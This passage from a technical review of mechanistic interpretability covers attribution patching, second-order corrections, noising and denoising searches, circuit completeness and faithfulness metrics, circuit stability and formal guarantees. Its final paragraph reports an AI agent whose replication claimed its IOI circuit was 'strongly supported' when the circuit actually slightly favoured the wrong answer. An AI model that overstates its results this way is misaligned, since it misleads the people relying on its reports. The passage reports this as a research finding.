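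Scores from integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on all six tasks, always higher than the plain estimate's. But the plain estimate ranked the full set of connections better. The advantage of integrated gradients was mostly in the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

Exact patching didn't always produce the best circuits. On a task that asks for a word's category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"), one version of integrated gradients found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, but exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that the successful circuit may have left out important components that lower performance. They also found that component overlap between circuits is a poor guide to faithfulness. The word-category and capitals circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, but the word-category circuit scored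 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.20 on the word-category task.

### A second-order correction

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, June 2026) argues that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting only for a neuron's own curvature led to errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

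Their remedy adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ = a′ − a is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. One extra backward pass computes the new term without computing all of H. If the change is too large for a single step, the researcher can split it into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one.

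In the attention example, the single-step correction raises the estimate only from 0.08 to 0.39, because the curvature at a saturated point is also tiny. With five steps, the estimate is 3.68, within 5% of the exact value of 3.51.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of all exact effects. The table shows six of their fourteen combinations of model and task.

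| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

The five-step correction works well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. According to the paper's text, one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but only one of the fourteen combinations in its main results shows a reduction that large (Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, from 7.41% to 0.62%). Even that result needs caution because, according to a note to the results, the way Gemma splits numbers into tokens is incompatible with the task.

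The results for facts are the most puzzling. Integrated gradients with ten steps also left an error of 63.91% in Pythia-410M, although both it and this correction should approach the exact effect with enough steps. Either the response is so irregular that ten steps are far too few, or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

Zhang and Wang also use the new term to flag estimates that may be inaccurate. They divide the term's size by the size of the original estimate and flag the estimate if the ratio is above 0.3. In the attention example, the ratio is about 4. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

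Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small on IOI by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th, while exact patching ranks it 7th. The paper calls it a duplicate token head, although Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous token head. Its warning ratio is 1.32, and the correction moves it up to 12th. For this circuit, the correction recovered all of the top 20 heads, one more than attribution patching alone.

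A perfect correction would still only reproduce exact patching of one component at a time. Interactions between components would need a separate term for every pair, and a head whose removal the model fully compensates for would correctly get an estimate of 0. Nanda suggests that the uncorrected straight-line estimate can accidentally flag a head that exact patching misses, because later heads may compensate exactly for a complete patch but not in proportion to a small change. A more accurate approximation would miss that head too.

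## Whether combining methods closes the gaps

Combining the methods closes some gaps because each misses different mechanisms. For example, direct logit attribution finds the heads that write the answer, and noising finds earlier heads that act through them.

A difference between the DLA and noising scores doesn't identify its cause. In the toy network, DLA exceeds noising by 2 for both W, whose output E erases, and N, which has B as a backup. To tell erasure from backup, a researcher needs a further experiment, such as stopping E from reading W.

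Even all these scores together can miss a dormant backup. Suppose the toy network has a sixth component, X, that never writes anything. In a second network, B and X swap roles, so X writes +2 when N is silent and B never writes. DLA, noising and denoising give both B and X a score of 0 in both networks, and every other component also has the same scores in both. Noising N and B together does distinguish the networks, because the logit difference falls by 3 if B is the backup and by 1 if X is. Path patching the connection from N to B would also distinguish them, but a researcher would have to think to test that connection.

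### Combining noising with denoising

Noising misses the inputs to an OR and denoising misses the inputs to an AND, so a search that uses both should find all of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method for finding circuits. The method classifies each component's incoming connections as AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to the output. For example, inputs of 1 and 1.5 give an output of 2.5, which falls to 1.5 without the first input and to 1 without the second.

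| Gate | Inputs found by noising | Inputs found by denoising | Smallest set that reproduces the behaviour | Smallest set whose removal destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One or none | All | Any one |
| OR | One or none | All | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

Whether a search finds one input to an OR gate or neither depends on the algorithm. Chen and colleagues tested three. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and permanently removes those that make little difference. Removing the first input has no effect but makes the second essential, so the search order determines which one stays. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, treating them all together, and also keeps one of the two inputs, depending on its starting values. Edge attribution patching scores each connection while all the others are intact, so it finds neither.

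The combined method runs noising and denoising in parallel and adds or averages the results. Chen and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and an agreement task (completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves"), using circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did noticeably more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, as the theory predicts.

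The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on IOI, two circuits disagreed on an average of 89.6 fewer connections with EdgePruning, 21.8 fewer with ACDC and 4.7 fewer with edge attribution patching. Two circuits of that size with nothing in common would disagree on 2,000 connections. The paper gives only the reductions, so it's hard to judge how much variation was left.

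With ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did, so Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. That description undersells the work a little. The theory predicts no gain here, because a second input to an OR gate adds nothing to what the circuit can do.

They also used the two searches to label each connection by gate type: AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. On IOI, the AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles, such as S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover. The OR gates combined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed an S-inhibition head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output.

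These labels are less reliable than the search results. If the noising circuit has 100 connections and the denoising circuit has 60, at least 40 connections are labeled AND, regardless of their actual function. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using circuits of equal size, but the labels still depend on the threshold. In the toy network, noising N has an effect of 1 and denoising N has an effect of 3, so N would count as ADDER with a threshold of 0.5 and as OR with a threshold of 2.

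The results also depend on the corrupted prompt. Chen and colleagues replaced only the second "John", so "Mary" was still in the prompt for the name movers to copy. With ABC prompts, denoising name mover 9.9 has a far larger effect than noising it, which looks much more like an OR gate.

The combined search would still miss a dormant backup like B, because the theory assumes that both inputs to an OR gate are active on the clean prompt.

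### Testing groups of components

Group ablation can find dormant backups, but the number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At 100 runs a second, testing them on one prompt would take under two minutes for the pairs and 81 minutes for the triples. Testing them on 1,000 prompts would take 29 hours for the pairs and 56 days for the triples. Larger models have many more groups. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts up to 1,188 heads and MLP layers in the models it studies, enough for 705,078 pairs and about 279 million triples.

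Testing every pair of heads is feasible in a small model but often isn't enough. If any one of three heads is sufficient for a task, removing two of them has no effect. The IOI circuit has 11 name movers and backup name movers, and GPT-2 small has about 9 quadrillion possible groups of 11 heads, too many to test. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two extra runs per head, but it has to start from a group that someone has already found.

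Removing more components also disturbs the model more, whichever components they are, so a useful control is to remove a random group with the same number of heads and MLP layers, as Li and Subramani do.

Joint patching, as in Kadu and colleagues' four-point contrast, can reveal interactions that do not appear when only one component changes. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small as thoroughly as they tested theirs would take about 2.6 million combinations of values per prompt and would still miss interactions among three heads.

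Checking for off-distribution activations can expose patches that work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. But a strict check would also rule out the experiments that find backups. In the toy network, N is always active on ordinary IOI prompts, so B acts only in a state the network never reaches without intervention. It makes more sense to keep the result and conclude only that B can take over from N but contributes nothing while N is working.

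| Combination | Blind spot it removes | What it still misses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA and ablation | Heads that work through others, and writers whose loss the model makes up for | The cause of a difference between the scores, and dormant backups | A run for each component, and a choice of replacement values |
| Noising and denoising | Inputs to AND and OR gates | Dormant backups, and which components interact | About twice the runs, and gate labels that depend on the threshold |
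| Group ablation | Dormant backups in the tested groups | Backups that only untested groups would reveal | Far more runs, and more general disruption |
| Joint patching of two sites | Interactions that vanish when one site changes alone | Interactions between three or more sites, and untested values | More states that ordinary prompts don't produce |
| Patching and an off-distribution check | Some effects of pathways that the model doesn't normally use | Unused pathways that open under ordinary-looking changes | A risk of discarding evidence for real backups |

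### What agreement between methods confirms

When several methods pick out the same heads, each counts as a separate confirmation only if the methods' errors are independent. Suppose an explanation of a circuit has a 50% chance of being right, and that a right explanation passes a given test 95% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. After three independent passes, the chance that the explanation is right rises to 97%. But if the same wrong explanations pass all three tests, three passes give no more evidence than one, and the chance is 76%.

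Methods that share prompts, a metric and a list of components tend to share blind spots. If the metric is the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits, a head that raises both equally scores 0 under direct logit attribution, noising and denoising. If a study covers only attention heads, no combination of methods will find an MLP layer. If all the prompts put the indirect object first, every method will miss heads that matter only when it comes second.

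A match with a published circuit can also be weak evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that runs experiments to explain what the components of known circuits do. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind it, could also list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which judged the matches, showed signs of remembering the circuit too.

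To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with scrambled values. Its accuracy on IOI dropped substantially when scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mix. The agent therefore relied on the evidence, although it may also have drawn on memory when fewer values were scrambled.

Published labels for heads aren't always reliable either. Earlier work had called head 2.6 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model a previous token head on IOI. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It might still behave that way on IOI prompts, but the label doesn't describe its general behavior.

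Predicting the model's behaviour on a new kind of prompt is a more independent test. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small rules out the name that appears twice, repeating the right name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text by itself doesn't explain the errors. This is good evidence that the model detects repeated names, but it doesn't confirm which heads do so.

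### Completeness and minimality

Besides completeness (whether the circuit still matches the full model after both lose the same heads), Wang and colleagues tested minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to be useful. With F for the average logit difference and C for the circuit, a head v passes if

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large for at least one set K of other heads in the circuit. Removing K first gives redundant heads a chance to show an effect.

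All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low. The weakest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04 logits.

The completeness test covered only ten random sets of heads, each class of heads, and ten sets from the greedy search, out of about 67 million possible sets. The greedy search found large gaps in the 26-head circuit and similarly large ones in the smaller circuit without the backup heads. Adding the backup heads therefore fixed the failures the team knew how to look for, but not the worst ones.

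Chen and colleagues use an easier definition, under which a circuit is complete if removing it destroys the behaviour. The IOI circuit passes this test, since ablating its 26 heads does even more damage than ablating every head. Because the same circuit fails the stricter test, a claim that a circuit is complete means little unless it states which definition it uses.

### How much the score depends on the test

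Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% also depends on how they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with different kinds of ablation. The original test ablated heads outside the circuit at specific token positions by replacing their outputs with averages. Replacing outputs with those from another prompt gave lower scores, as did ablating at every position. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.

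When the test replaced connections with their average values at specific positions, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test best matches the claimed circuit.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/3, or 83%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts (200% and 60%) gives 130%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average and still do badly on many prompts.

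Some disagreements between methods disappear once researchers define the circuit in the same way. Miller and colleagues studied a small compiled transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not when researchers swap in activations from another input, which leaves that information intact.

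An earlier evaluation tested algorithms that swapped in activations from other inputs against the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit that matched this swapping method and had all three algorithms search over connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Variation between searches

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary with the prompts and settings. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

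Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, where overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

Rewording the prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.799, than resampling did. But the rewording average excludes subject-verb agreement, which had no reworded prompts, so the difference doesn't show that circuits are more sensitive to resampling than to rewording.

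Many of these circuits also matched the full model poorly. In the resampling experiment, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Their disagreement with each other is therefore weak evidence about whether more accurate circuits would agree.

The greater-than results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model are more worrying. Two settings of the same method produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Yet their error rates were almost identical, at 20% and 19%.

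The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani searched for circuits in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, using two methods. The first was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The second, *relevance patching*, replaces the gradient with a score passed back through the network so that its total stays the same from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that the first method found for two different tasks.

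They also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. For each example, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLP layers, and they defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. With integrated gradients, this circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example, so the selections were consistent across examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

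A small difference could arise if both removals left the model unable to do anything. But on five of the six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing a random group of components of the same size and make-up. The circuits contained important components, but mostly ones that many tasks need. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

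Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27–29 points more than removing another task's, except on IOI, where removing the task's neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy at all. But a task's circuit typically covered less than 5% of the neurons selected for any one example.

Benchmarks can standardise such comparisons. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. They found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at locating circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) names edge attribution patching and a version with integrated gradients as the two best attribution methods. It also describes one of the benchmark's scores, which measures how closely circuits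 of different sizes match the full model's behaviour on a task. By Chen and colleagues' theory, such a score does not improve when a circuit includes the second input to an OR gate, so a method can rank highly and still produce incomplete circuits.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

However many prompts researchers test, a circuit may fail on one they didn't try. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves properties of neural networks to cover every input in a continuous region. With f_C for the circuit's output and f_G for the full network's, they require

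‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where δ is the largest difference they allow. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and have the software prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. A second guarantee holds the circuit's input fixed and varies the activations outside the circuit over all values that inputs in the region can produce.

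The table compares the method, across four image recognition tasks, with a search that checks only sampled inputs. Size means the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of image filters for the other tasks.

| Task | Sampled search: circuits that hold across the region | Sampled search: size and time | Proved search: circuits that hold | Proved search: size and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5, 0.23 s | 100% | 19.2, 2,971 s |
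| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6, 0.31 s | 100% | 15.8, 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9, 0.11 s | 100% | 29.6, 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8, 0.01 s | 100% | 6.8, 180 s |

The guarantees make the circuits only slightly larger but add a lot of computing time. All the networks are small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle leading models. The regions also consist of slight changes to particular images. The equivalent for a sentence isn't obvious, because the smallest possible change replaces a whole token.

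Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several grades of minimality. Suppose three components always contribute +3, +2 and −2 to a total. Removing any one of them changes the total, so the set seems minimal when components are tested one at a time, but removing the last two together leaves the total at 3. They prove that a one-by-one search avoids this error if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

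The IOI circuit doesn't meet that condition, because the smaller circuit matched the full model's logit difference more closely than the 26-head circuit did. With an allowed difference of 0.2, adding the remaining heads would make the smaller circuit unfaithful.

The condition holds for their combined guarantees if, among other things, the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs without intervention. But Grant and colleagues showed that swapping parts of activations usually creates unusual combinations, so that requirement would be hard to meet in a language model.

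A circuit proven to be the smallest possible can still be incomplete. If the model contains an OR gate, such a circuit must leave out all but one of the gate's inputs.

### Rerunning the experiments

Combining results from several studies also requires that the experiments work as described. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reruns the code of interpretability projects and compares the results with the written claims. Of the 30 projects it checked, more than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one inconsistency or insufficiently supported claim. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, plus 51 that they had missed.

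These rates are weak evidence about published research. People wrote only ten of the projects, and AI agents produced the other 20. Many of the failures were technical, such as missing packages, and a project failed a check if any one of three runs reported a problem. But some human-written projects had serious gaps. One, on removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper.

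A failed replication can also look like a successful one to anyone who reads only its written conclusion. In one project, an AI agent tried to reproduce the IOI circuit and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. But Bai and colleagues found that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name.
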